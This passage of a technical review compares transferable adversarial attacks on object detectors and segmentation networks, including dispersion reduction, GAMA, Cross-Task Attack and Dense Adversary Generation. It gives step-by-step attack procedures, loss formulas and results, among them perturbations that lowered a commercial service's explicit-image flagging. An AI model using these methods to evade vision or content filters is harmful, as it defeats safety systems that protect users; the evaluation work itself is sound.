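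The 52% may be how much higher TI-DIM's score is than dispersion reduction's. On a third set of images, from ImageNet, the average was 7.4 for dispersion reduction and 11.2 for TI-DIM, so TI-DIM's score is 51% higher, while dispersion reduction's is only 34% lower.

The 23% overstates the advantage of dispersion reduction because it compares runs of different lengths. The 16.7 for TI-DIM is an average over its 20-step runs, which left 18.7, and its 100-step runs, which left 14.7, while the 12.8 for dispersion reduction comes from 100-step runs alone. With 100 steps for both attacks, dispersion reduction left the detectors' scores 13% lower than TI-DIM did, and the segmentation networks' scores 14% lower than DIM, the best older attack on them. An evaluator who can do long runs would lose little by using one of the older attacks, and would lose nothing on YOLOv3.

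Dispersion reduction's advantage looks larger in tests on Google's commercial image service, Cloud Vision. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, first reported these tests, and the 2020 version repeats the figures. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, dispersion reduction lowered agreement with the service's original labels to 23%, compared with 41% for MI-FGSM and 39% for DIM. The service still flagged 35% of explicit images after dispersion reduction, compared with 62% after MI-FGSM and 57% after DIM. It read 4.1% of words correctly, compared with about 16% for both older attacks.

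Jia and colleagues ran MI-FGSM and DIM for only 20 steps in these tests, a setting that had made the older attacks look much weaker than they were on the open detectors. The gap on Google's service therefore doesn't show how a longer MI-FGSM run would have done. Still, the tests demonstrate that perturbations from a public classifier can disrupt a proprietary system for reading text or filtering content, even though these tasks differ from the classifier's.

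### Estimating the missing clean score

The main results omit scores on the unperturbed images, and published scores don't apply because the test images are only 224 or 299 pixels square. The study's code repository, *Dispersion Reduction Attack* (erbloo on GitHub), links to the test images, so anyone with the same detector weights could measure the missing scores.

In the meantime, the weakest attacks in the study give a lower limit on the clean scores, as long as those attacks don't improve the detectors. In a side experiment, Lu and colleagues tried a restricted version of dispersion reduction on VGG-16, explained below, which did much less damage. Among the runs on 224-pixel images at the full budget of 16/255, six of the seven victims have their highest COCO scores under this version. The side experiment left out SSD, whose highest score is under 20-step PGD from ResNet-152.

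| Victim | Clean mAP or mIoU is at least | After dispersion reduction | Share lost is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 44.6 | 19.8 | 55% |
| RetinaNet | 24.6 | 5.3 | 78% |
| SSD | 19.9 | 3.9 | 80% |
| Faster R-CNN | 18.1 | 2.5 | 86% |
| Mask R-CNN | 19.1 | 3.2 | 83% |
| DeepLabv3 | 52.7 | 17.2 | 67% |
| FCN | 38.5 | 12.9 | 66% |

All seven victims therefore lost more than half of their score, whatever their exact clean scores were. The percentages don't give a reliable ranking of the victims, because each lower limit on a clean score may be close to the true value or far below it.

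The ImageNet scores compare each victim's output under attack with its own clean output, which counts as 100. Dispersion reduction on VGG-16 lowered the score to 1.2 for Faster R-CNN, 3.6 for RetinaNet, 17.0 for YOLOv3 and 16.5 for DeepLabv3. Plain PGD with 100 steps lowered it to 2.8, 7.0, 18.7 and 17.5, respectively. The scores also fall when an attack removes boxes that were wrong to begin with, but they rule out the possibility that the victims already performed so poorly on such small images that the attacks could do little further damage.

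The study also did not include random noise as a control, so some of the loss may come from general distortion of the image. Such distortion is unlikely to account for most of the loss. In *Corrupting Attention* (2026), a study of attacks on transformer detectors, random noise with the same budget as the attack lowered a DETR model's mAP only from 42.1 to 39.9. But that model received images of normal size, and noise might do more harm to a detector that already performs poorly on shrunken images.

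Testing with a smaller budget is another check on distortion. Lu and colleagues ran a short test at 8/255, with 20 steps of size 1. Under dispersion reduction on VGG-16, YOLOv3 scored 31.5, compared with 21.2 at the full budget, and DeepLabv3 scored 34.4, compared with 20.8. Against the lower limits in the table, YOLOv3 still lost at least 13 points and DeepLabv3 at least 18. The perturbations therefore still transferred considerably from classifiers at half the budget, though there is no result at the 4/255 that Wang and colleagues recommend.

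### How dispersion reduction works

The idea behind dispersion reduction is an analogy with contrast. Lowering a photograph's contrast makes the objects in it hard to see, and Lu and colleagues reasoned that lowering the "contrast" of a network's internal features would make objects hard for later layers to detect. They measure this contrast by the standard deviation of the feature map, the typical distance of its values from their mean. The attack repeats five steps:

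1. Run the image through the classifier as far as a chosen middle layer and keep the feature map. In VGG-16 this is the seventh of 13 convolutional layers.
2. Compute the standard deviation of all the values in the map.
3. Compute the gradient of the standard deviation with respect to every pixel.
4. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers the standard deviation.
5. Clip each pixel back to within 16 of its original value, then start again with the changed image.

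The attack needs no label and never runs the classifier's later layers, so it doesn't matter which classes the classifier was trained on. The same procedure works on images that contain many objects or no objects from ImageNet's classes. Lu and colleagues expect the perturbation to transfer because early and middle layers detect simple patterns, which they presume are similar across vision models for different tasks.

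The side experiment tested which part of the feature map matters. In one version, the attack lowered the standard deviation among only the highest 20% of values. This restricted attack left Faster R-CNN at 18.1, compared with 2.9 for the full attack with the same 20 steps. Making the strongest values more alike evidently does little harm if they still stand out from the rest.

The other version confined the attack to a box half as high and half as wide as the feature map, placed over the map's strongest region, and changed only the matching part of the image. This faint change to roughly a quarter of the image lowered Faster R-CNN to 3.2 and YOLOv3 to 21.6, almost as low as the full attack did (2.9 and 21.2). The objects may well be in the strongest region, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often the box covered them.

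### Testing the covariance argument

Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why flattening the features should cause errors. They treat everything after the chosen layer as a single linear step. The classifier's logit, or raw score, for class $c$ is then $y_c = w_c \cdot a$, where $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ are the features and $w_c$ holds the weights for that class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

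A small step that lowers the standard deviation changes the features from $a$ to $a - \alpha\,\partial\,\mathrm{Std}(a)/\partial a$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. With the exact gradient, which Jia and colleagues give, the logit changes by

$$\Delta y_c = -\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_c, a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

The 2020 version has a different constant in front, which doesn't affect the sign. The covariance is positive when a class has its larger weights on the most active features. Lu and colleagues argue that it must be positive for the correct class, since that class has the largest logit, and that the attack therefore always lowers that logit.

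Suppose the features are (12, 8, 0, 0). Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 6. If "minivan" has the weights (2, 1, 0, 0), its logit is 32 and its covariance with the features is 17/3. A step with $\alpha = 9$ moves each feature halfway to the mean, giving (8.5, 6.5, 2.5, 2.5), and halves the standard deviation. The formula gives a change of −9 × (17/3) / 6, or −8.5, which matches the drop in the logit from 32 to 23.5.

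Whether the label changes depends on the other classes. The table adds two of them and shows all three logits as the features flatten to (5, 5, 5, 5).

| Class | Weights | Original logit | Standard deviation halved | Features flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minivan | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 32 | 23.5 | 15 |
| Trailer truck | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Stone wall | (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 10 | 15 | 20 |

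The logit for "trailer truck" never exceeds the logit for "minivan", because both fall. The logit for "stone wall" does, but only after the standard deviation has dropped by more than 81%. To change the decision, the attack must therefore close the gap between the logits of the correct class $c$ and another class $j$, not just lower the correct class's logit. This gap changes in proportion to $\mathrm{Cov}(w_c - w_j, a)$.

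A large logit also doesn't guarantee a positive covariance. A class with the weights (3, 3, 3, 3) would have a logit of 60 for the original features and would win easily. But its weights have zero covariance with those features, so its logit would still be 60 if the features were flat.

The covariance argument may suit detectors better than classifiers. Lu and colleagues point out that $y_c$ could be any activation that is large when the network finds something, such as a detector's confidence in a box. Pushing the score for a car below the detector's threshold removes the box even if no other class scores higher. But the linear model leaves out the nonlinear layers that follow the attacked one, and a perturbation can only push the features roughly in the intended direction. The argument makes the attack plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from the measured scores.

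### Choosing the layer

Unlike the older attacks, this one requires choosing which layer to attack. Jia and colleagues compared a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 on 1,000 ImageNet images and concluded that middle layers transfer best. The detector scores for VGG-16 agree, with both detectors scoring lowest after the middle-layer attack. RetinaNet scored 31.8, 18.3 and 34.0 after attacks on the shallow, middle and deep layers, and YOLOv3 scored 42.3, 33.8 and 41.5.

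With ResNet-152, attacking the deep layer did more damage to RetinaNet and YOLOv3 than attacking the middle layer. The deep layer lowered them to 20.5 and 38.5, compared with 29.5 and 41.6 for the middle layer. The middle layer worked better only against the two classifiers in the same test. Both versions of the study still used the middle layer of ResNet-152 from then on, so the attack might have done more damage to some detectors with a deeper layer.

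Lu and colleagues later tested 11 layers of VGG-16 on VOC images and again found the middle ones best. The standard deviation also fell furthest in those layers, so they suggested choosing the layer by that drop. An evaluator can measure the drop on the surrogate alone, which keeps the test black-box. However, their layer comparison used VOC images and several of the same victim models as the main results, and the older attacks had no similar tuning. This could have given dispersion reduction a small advantage.

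### Raising dispersion instead

If flattening the features were the reason the attack works, then doing the opposite should fail. Haleta, Likhomanov and Sokol (2021), in *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification*, tried it. Their attack changes the image so that the standard deviation of a middle layer goes up, using the loss

$$l(x) = \eta \cdot \mathrm{Std}(f_i(x_0)) - \mathrm{Std}(f_i(x))$$

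where $x_0$ is the original image, $x$ the perturbed one and $f_i$ the output of layer $i$. Minimising this loss raises the second term. They set $\eta$ to 2, which suggests a goal of doubling the original standard deviation. In the formula as printed, the first term is a constant with no effect on the gradient, so $\eta$ could matter only as part of a rule for when to stop.

Haleta and colleagues computed the perturbations on ImageNet classifiers, using a budget of 16/255, 200 steps and a layer about 45% of the way through the network. They tested the perturbations on COCO images against DeepLabv3 and detectors that included YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN. Raising the dispersion did more damage than lowering it in most of their comparisons, but the difference was often small, with DeepLabv3 the clearest exception. Both attacks beat FGSM and a basic iterative attack, but they did not compare them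 with MI-FGSM, DIM or TI-DIM, the strongest of the older attacks in the 2020 study.

In practice, the reversed attack works about as well as the original, but under the covariance argument it should make the classifier more certain of the right answer. In the worked example, reversing the sign of the step moves the features further apart and raises the "minivan" logit from 32 to 40.5. Lowering the correct logit by flattening the features therefore can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation that fits both attacks is that later layers make errors when their input is unlike anything in their training, whichever way the attack has distorted it.

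Haleta and colleagues attribute the advantage of raising dispersion to correlations between features. Many features in a layer rise and fall together, while others move in opposite directions. Flattening has to bring the opposed features to the same value, which is difficult within a small perturbation budget, but driving them further apart only exaggerates an existing pattern. The researchers illustrate this with correlations in one layer of MobileNetV2 and don't test whether networks with more opposed features are more vulnerable.

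Their tests of layer depth, which used classifiers as victims, also qualify the advice to attack the middle layers. Transfer peaked clearly near the middle of VGG-16, but it fluctuated with depth in ResNet-101, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3. They suggest that shortcut connections in the first two, and the mixing of filter sizes in Inception-v3, make the progression from simple to complex features less orderly. They broadly agree with Lu and colleagues on the number of steps, finding that 100 were enough for a good success rate and more than 500 were not worth the time.

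### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies resemble the 2020 design but do not repeat it. The closest is *The Unseen Adversaries*, which includes clean scores at normal image size. Combining its patches with natural noise lowered YOLOv8's mAP from 36.7 to 15.9 and YOLOv11's from 45.7 to 25.5. Newer YOLO models are therefore vulnerable to changes not designed for them. But a visible patch differs from a faint perturbation, and the noise probably caused much of the loss, as it did for Faster R-CNN in the same study.

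*Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) examines transfer between CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and two victim models that start from CLIP's weights, the detector DenseCLIP and the segmentation network ZegCLIP. Successful transfer between these models would be weak evidence that perturbations also transfer to a victim whose backbone has a separate origin, such as YOLOv3 in the 2020 study.

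A test in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) includes clean scores but uses a detector as the surrogate. PGD perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN-type detector with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered that detector's mAP from 33.5 to 0.02. They lowered the mAP of a second detector, with a MobileNet backbone, only from 53.7 to 45.0, a relative drop of 16%. The budget was 16/255, as in the 2020 study, but the attack ran for only 10 steps, so the small drop doesn't mean that detectors are worse surrogates than classifiers.

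Large comparisons of transfer attacks still focus on classifiers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) benchmarks attacks on image classification and covers detection and segmentation only in its review of other work. To test current detectors, an evaluator would have to rerun the 2020 test with normal image sizes, a score on clean images, a noise control and equally long runs for every attack.

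## Testing with generators trained against classifiers

PGD and dispersion reduction compute a new perturbation for every image. A generator is instead a network trained to turn any image into a perturbed copy in a single pass. It is trained against a classifier with fixed weights and learns to make changes that disrupt how the classifier processes the image.

*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) tested such perturbations on four detectors, and *Cross-Task Attack* (Zeng, Gong and Jiang, 2024) tested them on two detectors and two segmentation networks. Both report large drops in performance, but neither relied on an ImageNet classifier alone.

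### How the training works

The generator is an image-to-image network. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, set out the training loop that most of these attacks share:

1. The generator receives a batch of clean photographs and outputs an altered version of each.
2. A projection clips every pixel value to within the budget of its original value.
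3. The surrogate classifier processes the clean and the altered images, and the attacker records the features from one middle layer.
4. A loss compares the two sets of features. It is low when they differ.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the generator's weights to lower the loss, while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

In symbols, training looks for the generator weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos\left(f_k(x'),\,f_k(x)\right)\right],\qquad x' = P_\varepsilon(G_\theta(x))$$

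where $G_\theta$ is the generator, $P_\varepsilon$ the projection and $f_k$ the output of the classifier's layer $k$. The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. PGD adjusts the pixels of one image, whereas this procedure adjusts weights that serve all images.

The formula is the loss of BIA (Beyond ImageNet Attack). Two older attacks, GAP and CDA, compare the classifier's final outputs instead of its middle features. A third, TAP, compares middle features, but by their squared distance. Some papers call TAP "LTP" or "TDA", so readers may think these are three different attacks.

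### What changes for the evaluator

Once trained, a generator needs no gradients, labels or surrogate. Attacking 5,000 images with 100 steps of PGD takes 500,000 forward and backward passes through the surrogate, while a generator needs only 5,000 forward passes. But the generator must first be trained, which took Aich and colleagues about one hour on PASCAL VOC and ten on COCO with one graphics card. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet for about 33 hours, compared with 12 for BIA. A generator therefore saves time mainly in large or repeated tests.

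The evaluator can reuse a generator at a smaller perturbation budget by clipping its output more tightly. Yang and colleagues trained theirs at 10/255 and tested it on nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, whose clean accuracy averaged 90.8%. The average fell to 43.9% at the full budget and to 72.1% when the output was clipped to 6/255. A generator trained at 6/255 might lower accuracy further, so clipping can understate the risk at small budgets.

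Results also vary between training runs. Aich and colleagues trained the same generator five times, and one victim classifier's score under attack ranged from 45.5 to 50.9. A difference of two or three points between two generators may therefore disappear if they are retrained.

Finally, the result depends on the training images, which must not overlap with the test images and should be ones a real attacker could obtain. A generator trained on the victim's own dataset has an advantage that PGD on a public classifier lacks.

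### Cross-Task Attack: moving attention off the objects

Cross-Task Attack (CTA) replaces the feature comparison with a target for the classifier's "attention", which here means a Grad-CAM heatmap, not the attention layers of a transformer. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the predicted class's score to find which features in the last convolutional layer raise that score, and marks where they lie in the image.

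Zeng and colleagues argue that models for different tasks look at different parts of an image. Moving a classifier's attention away from one region may simply move it to another region that a detector uses. They therefore direct it towards areas that all the tasks neglect:

1. Compute heatmaps of the clean image with a ResNet-50 classifier, an SSD detector and a U-Net segmentation network.
2. Average the three maps and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. This is the co-attention map.
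3. Subtract it from 1 to get the anti-attention map, which is high where the three models paid little attention.
4. Perturb the image with the generator and compute a new heatmap with the frozen ResNet-50.
5. Adjust the generator to reduce the mean squared difference between the new heatmap and the anti-attention map.

Suppose the three models give a car in the street photograph values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a patch of sky 0.1, 0 and 0.2. If rescaling changes nothing, co-attention is 0.8 for the car and 0.1 for the sky, so the targets are 0.2 and 0.9. If a perturbed image's heatmap has values of 0.6 on the car and 0.3 on the sky, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. Training reduces both errors by lowering the heatmap's value on the car and raising it on the sky. The loss uses no labels, boxes or masks.

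CTA's generator receives gradients only through the classifier, but a detector and a segmentation network help set its target, so the attack doesn't depend on the classifier alone. Zeng and colleagues don't test a target made only from the classifier's heatmap, so the contribution of the other two models is unknown.

Each perturbation budget had its own generator, trained on the VOC 2012 training images and tested on the validation images. The victim models were also trained on VOC. The table gives mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmentation networks, first at a budget of 10/255 and then at 16/255.

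| Perturbation | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | DeepLabv3 | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 51.2 | 76.3 | 70.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 56.9 / 53.7 | 47.3 / 44.7 | 74.7 / 71.2 | 66.8 / 64.2 |
| Dispersion reduction | 45.8 / 38.0 | 38.5 / 30.9 | 66.1 / 59.1 | 57.0 / 50.0 |
| Combined classifier attack | 37.7 / 27.1 | 31.4 / 18.9 | 59.2 / 38.1 | 46.4 / 29.5 |
| CTA | 31.1 / 19.5 | 31.1 / 16.5 | 58.7 / 32.1 | 43.2 / 22.7 |

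At 16/255, CTA removed 58% of DeepLabv3's score and about two thirds of each other model's score. Noise removed 7% to 13%, so general distortion explains little of the damage. The smaller budget weakened CTA considerably, especially on DeepLabv3, which lost only 23%.

The most informative comparison is with the combined classifier attack, which computes a separate perturbation for each image from a classifier's ordinary loss. It adds random changes to the image's frequencies, scale and size, plus the gradient smoothing of the translation-invariant method. It does not target attention, yet at 10/255 it came within half a point of CTA on Faster R-CNN and DeepLabv3. CTA's lead was larger on YOLOv3 and at 16/255, where it ranged from 2.4 to 7.6 points. Steering attention may help, but transfer to other tasks doesn't require it. The classifier attack lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 51.2 to 18.9,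 which fits poorly with Zeng and colleagues' explanation that attacks built for one task fail on others.

### Dispersion reduction in the same test

Zeng and colleagues also tested dispersion reduction, which reduces the variation in a classifier's intermediate features, against two ImageNet classifiers. It lowered accuracy by an average of 13.92 percentage points across both classifiers and both perturbation budgets. At a budget of 16/255, VGG-19 fell from 72.9% to 46.2% and Inception-ResNet-v2 from 80.8% to 64.4%. The combined classifier attack left both below 1%.

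Dispersion reduction did proportionally more harm to the detectors than to the classifiers. Averaged in the same way, it removed 17 points of mAP, or 31% of the clean score, compared with 18% of the classifiers' accuracy. (The paper's text gives the mAP loss as 20.6, which doesn't match its table.) An evaluator who ranked attacks by their effect on classifiers would have placed dispersion reduction far too low for detectors, though the combined attack still harmed the detectors more.

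The losses are also much smaller than in the 2020 test by Lu and colleagues. Dispersion reduction at 16/255 cut Faster R-CNN's score by 40%, compared with at least 86% on COCO in 2020. The small images in the 2020 test may have made its detectors easier to disrupt, but the two studies also used different detector weights and training data. Identifying the cause would require rerunning the test at several image sizes.

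### CTA against adversarially trained victims

Adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to a model's training data, gave limited protection against CTA. Zeng and colleagues retrained Faster R-CNN and FCN this way, which lowered their scores on clean images to 45.9 and 59.7. Under attack at 10/255, the retrained models scored 32.6 and 46.7, better than the ordinary ones. At 16/255 they did only slightly better than the ordinary models, with Faster R-CNN scoring 19.4 compared with 16.5, and FCN 24.1 compared with 22.7.

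The retrained FCN scored 58.7 under dispersion reduction at 10/255, slightly above its 57.9 with Gaussian noise. A developer who tested only with that attack would have concluded that the defence worked.

### GAMA: surrogates for images with several objects

Aich and colleagues used multi-label classifiers as surrogates instead of single-label ImageNet classifiers. A multi-label classifier decides separately for each class whether it is present. They trained both the surrogates and the generators on VOC or COCO images.

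GAMA also uses CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. Before training, the attacker writes prompts such as "a photo depicts car and bicycle" for pairs of classes that occur together in the dataset. For each training image, CLIP then identifies the least similar of a random selection of prompts. If $z$ and $\hat z$ are the surrogate's features for the clean and perturbed images, $\rho_{img}$ is CLIP's vector for the clean image and $\rho_{txt}$ its vector for the unsuitable prompt, the generator minimises

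$$\cos(\hat z, z)\;-\;\frac{1}{K}\lVert \rho_{img}-\hat z\rVert^2\;+\;\frac{1}{K}\left(\lVert \hat z-\rho_{txt}\rVert^2+\left[\alpha-\lVert \hat z-z\rVert\right]_+\right)$$

The first two terms push the perturbed features away from both descriptions of the clean image. The last part pulls them towards the wrong prompt and adds a penalty if they are within $\alpha$ of the clean features. $K$ is the length of the vectors. The subtraction only works if the surrogate's features have 512 dimensions, as CLIP's do, which determines the layer the attacker uses.

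The detector tests used COCO images and a perturbation budget of 10/255, and every attack used a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Scores in the table are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The second column lists the dataset used to train both the generator and the surrogate.

| Attack | Training data | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | DETR | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.2 | 55.4 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
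| GAP | VOC | 38.9 | 36.2 | 36.3 | 40.8 |
| CDA | VOC | 30.5 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 28.1 |
| TAP | VOC | 40.0 | 34.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| BIA | VOC | 32.1 | 27.5 | 20.5 | 25.6 |
| GAMA | VOC | 17.2 | 13.8 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| GAP | COCO | 18.7 | 14.5 | 9.7 | 10.8 |
| CDA | COCO | 32.2 | 30.1 | 23.7 | 27.4 |
| TAP | COCO | 16.7 | 15.1 | 8.7 | 12.3 |
| BIA | COCO | 15.2 | 14.4 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| GAMA | COCO | 15.4 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 10.0 |

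When the generators were trained on VOC, GAMA did far more damage than the other four attacks. When they were trained on COCO, most of that lead disappeared, and BIA did slightly more damage than GAMA to Faster R-CNN. Switching to COCO more than halved Faster R-CNN's scores under GAP, TAP and BIA but hardly changed them under CDA or GAMA. The images aren't the only possible reason, since the surrogate's training also changed and the generators trained about ten times as long.

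The choice of surrogate also mattered. A GAMA generator trained on COCO against a DenseNet-169 produced the lowest scores: 7.8 for Faster R-CNN, 6.4 for RetinaNet, 3.7 for DETR and 4.7 for Deformable DETR. The VOC results better indicate how an attack on a proprietary detector would perform, because an outsider would seldom have the detector's training data. DETR, which resists many other transferred attacks, scored lower than Faster R-CNN in all 25 attacks that Aich and colleagues tested on both.

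The exact size of these losses is uncertain. Aich and colleagues state that they resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels, yet their clean score for Faster R-CNN, 58.2, is almost the same as the 58.1 that Nguyen and colleagues measured in a standard evaluation. If Aich and colleagues shrank only the attacked images, the shrinking caused part of each loss.

If all the attacked images had the same size, shrinking alone can't have lowered a detector's score below what it got under its weakest attack. That score was at least 36 for each detector. Even relative to those scores, the DenseNet-169 generator reduced every detector's score by more than 80%. The strong transfer is therefore real, but the percentages calculated from the clean scores may be too high.

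The detector tests also compare GAMA only with other generators, so they give no evidence that a generator transfers better than a long run of DIM or another attack on individual images. The paper nevertheless describes such attacks as transferring poorly.

### Broad claims tested only on classifiers

Many papers on generators claim transfer to unknown models and "domains" but don't test a detector or segmentation network. A new domain is usually a different set of photographs, such as aircraft instead of ImageNet's mix of subjects, and the attacked model is still a classifier.

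In *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, Aich, Li and colleagues (2022) present LPD-Attack, which trains a generator to make each patch of the feature map unlike the same patch in the clean image and more like that image's other patches. They describe their hardest setting as one in which the attacker doesn't know the victim's task, though in practice the task changes from multi-label to single-label classification. With a VOC-trained ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the attack reduced the average accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers from 73.8% to 45.1%, but this test didn't measure its effect on boxes or masks.

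Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *FACL-Attack*, likewise present their attack as suited to victim models that are completely unknown. Their training method randomises the lowest and highest frequencies of each image and separates clean from perturbed features in the middle frequencies. Their main tests use only classifiers as victims. The attack reduced average accuracy on the nine bird, car and aircraft models from 90.9% to 44.1%.

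The same three researchers also tested their prompt-driven attack, PDCL-Attack, only on classifiers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. PDCL-Attack revises GAMA's loss so that it no longer compares the surrogate's features directly with CLIP's. The attack's average results hide large differences between target models. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.6% to 20.9%, but lowered that of ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, only from 80.9% to 72.5%. Strong results on convolutional classifiers are therefore poor evidence that an attack will work on a detector with a transformer backbone.

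Even the classifier results can vary widely between papers. The GAMA and LPD-Attack studies share several researchers, and both tested GAP with a VOC-trained ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 10/255 and the same six types of ImageNet classifier. The classifiers' average accuracy under GAP was 50.1% in the GAMA study and 73.1% in the LPD-Attack study, where GAP had almost no effect. Under TAP, it was 43.6% and 69.9%, respectively. The studies trained their generators for different numbers of epochs and with different batch sizes, which may explain part of the gap. Anyone comparing a new generator with GAP or TAP should retrain both instead of copying published scores.

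## Comparing with attacks built on detectors and segmenters

An evaluator can also compute perturbations on another public detector or segmentation network. The best-known early results suggest that perturbations built on detectors transfer to other detectors less well than classifier-crafted ones, even though they can target boxes and object scores directly. In 2017, perturbations from one Faster R-CNN barely affected another with a different backbone, while classifier-crafted PGD perturbations in the 2020 study cut a Faster R-CNN's score by more than 70%. But the 2017 perturbations were far smaller, and the later studies that come closest to a fair comparison each leave some other difference uncontrolled.

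### How Dense Adversary Generation works

Xie and colleagues designed Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) around something detectors and segmentation networks have in common: both classify many targets in one image. For a segmentation network the targets are pixels, and for Faster R-CNN they are region proposals. DAG tries to make the network misclassify all of them:

1. Pick a wrong label for every target. DAG shuffles the classes at random for each image, so all "car" targets might get the label "sofa" and all "person" targets the label "bird".
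2. Run the network and find the targets that it still classifies correctly.
3. For each of these, compute the gradient that raises the wrong label's score and lowers the correct label's score. Add up the gradients.
4. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and add it to the image.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when the network classifies no target correctly, or after 150 iterations for a detector and 200 for a segmentation network.

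The loss that DAG lowers is the summed difference between the two scores,

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(x,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x,t_n)\right]$$

where $t_n$ is a target in the image $x$, $l_n$ its correct label, $l'_n$ the wrong one, and $f$ the network's raw score for a label. Suppose a proposal on the nearer car in the street photograph scores 9 for "car" and 1 for "sofa". It adds 8 to the loss. Once its "car" score has dropped to 4 and its "sofa" score has risen to 5, the network misclassifies it, and DAG leaves it out of the next gradient. The same happens if "bus" overtakes "car" first, because any error is enough. DAG therefore spends its effort on the targets that still resist. It also ignores background targets, so it doesn't try to create objects in empty parts of the image.

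Choosing the targets is harder for a detector than for a segmentation network. A segmentation network's targets are pixels, which stay fixed, but Faster R-CNN's region proposal network generates new boxes when the image is perturbed. If DAG has attacked only the original proposals, about 300 per image, the detector may still classify the new ones correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression (NMS) from 0.70 to 0.90, which leaves about 3,000 proposals. Almost any new box is then only a few pixels away from one of these.

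Of the 3,000 proposals, DAG targets only those that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and score above 0.1 for that object's class. Denser proposals made the attack stronger on both the surrogate and a second model with the same architecture, but DAG needed more iterations.

### The 2017 transfer results

Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on four Faster R-CNN models. Two used ZFNet, a small early network, as the backbone, and two used VGG-16. For each backbone, one model was trained on VOC 2007 images and the other on both VOC 2007 and VOC 2012. They used R-FCN, a related two-stage detector with a ResNet-101 backbone, only to test transfer. The table gives mAP on the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007.

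| Perturbation from | ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, both | VGG, 2007 | VGG, both | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet, 2007 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet, both | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 74.68 |
| VGG, 2007 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 74.79 |
| VGG, both | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 72.78 |
| Sum of ZFNet, both and VGG, both | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 67.25 |
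| The same sum, shuffled | 58.51 | 61.09 | 68.68 | 71.78 | 77.71 |

Perturbations generated on the ZFNet model trained on VOC 2007 lowered that model's score by 55.09 points. The same perturbations lowered the score of the ZFNet model with more training data by 38.92 points, a transfer rate (the victim's drop divided by the surrogate's drop) of 0.71. They lowered the score of the VGG model trained on VOC 2007 by only 3.13 points, a rate of 0.06. Overlapping training images may explain part of the high rate between the ZFNet models. When Xie and colleagues used a ZFNet victim trained on entirely different images, its score fell from 56.03 to 25.40, a rate of 0.56.

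Segmentation networks gave similar results. Perturbations from an FCN with an AlexNet backbone lowered the mIoU of a second AlexNet FCN, trained on more images, from 48.92 to 7.94, but lowered that of a VGG FCN only from 65.49 to 64.82. Perturbations from the VGG FCN lowered the mIoU of a DeepLab network with a VGG backbone from 70.72 to 45.16, but lowered that of a DeepLab network with a ResNet-101 backbone only from 76.11 to 73.98.

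In a test of transfer between segmentation and detection, on 687 images from the VOC 2012 segmentation set, perturbations from the VGG FCN lowered a VGG Faster R-CNN from 68.88 to 56.33 mAP. Perturbations from the ZFNet Faster R-CNN lowered the same detector only to 66.63, less than a fifth of that loss. In the opposite direction, perturbations from the VGG Faster R-CNN lowered the VGG FCN from 54.87 to 43.06 mIoU.

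Because perturbations from one architecture had so little effect on another, Xie and colleagues assumed that adding several together wouldn't weaken any of them. The sum in the table supports this, since it damaged each surrogate almost as much as that surrogate's own perturbation did. It also lowered R-FCN's score by 10.81 points, compared with 3.38 and 5.28 for its two parts separately. Shuffling the sum's rows and columns reduced the drop to 0.35 points, so the pattern caused nearly all of the damage.

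The most quoted result comes from adding together perturbations computed on two detectors and two segmentation networks. The sum lowered R-FCN's score from 80.20 to 64.52, while the strongest single perturbation lowered it to 73.86. The test used only 110 images for VOC's 20 classes and had no control with shuffled perturbations. The sum was also larger than any single perturbation, so some of the extra damage may come from its size. An evaluator could check this by scaling the sum down to the size of a single perturbation. Weighted ensembles avoid the problem by computing one perturbation on several models within a fixed size limit.

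### How small the DAG perturbations were

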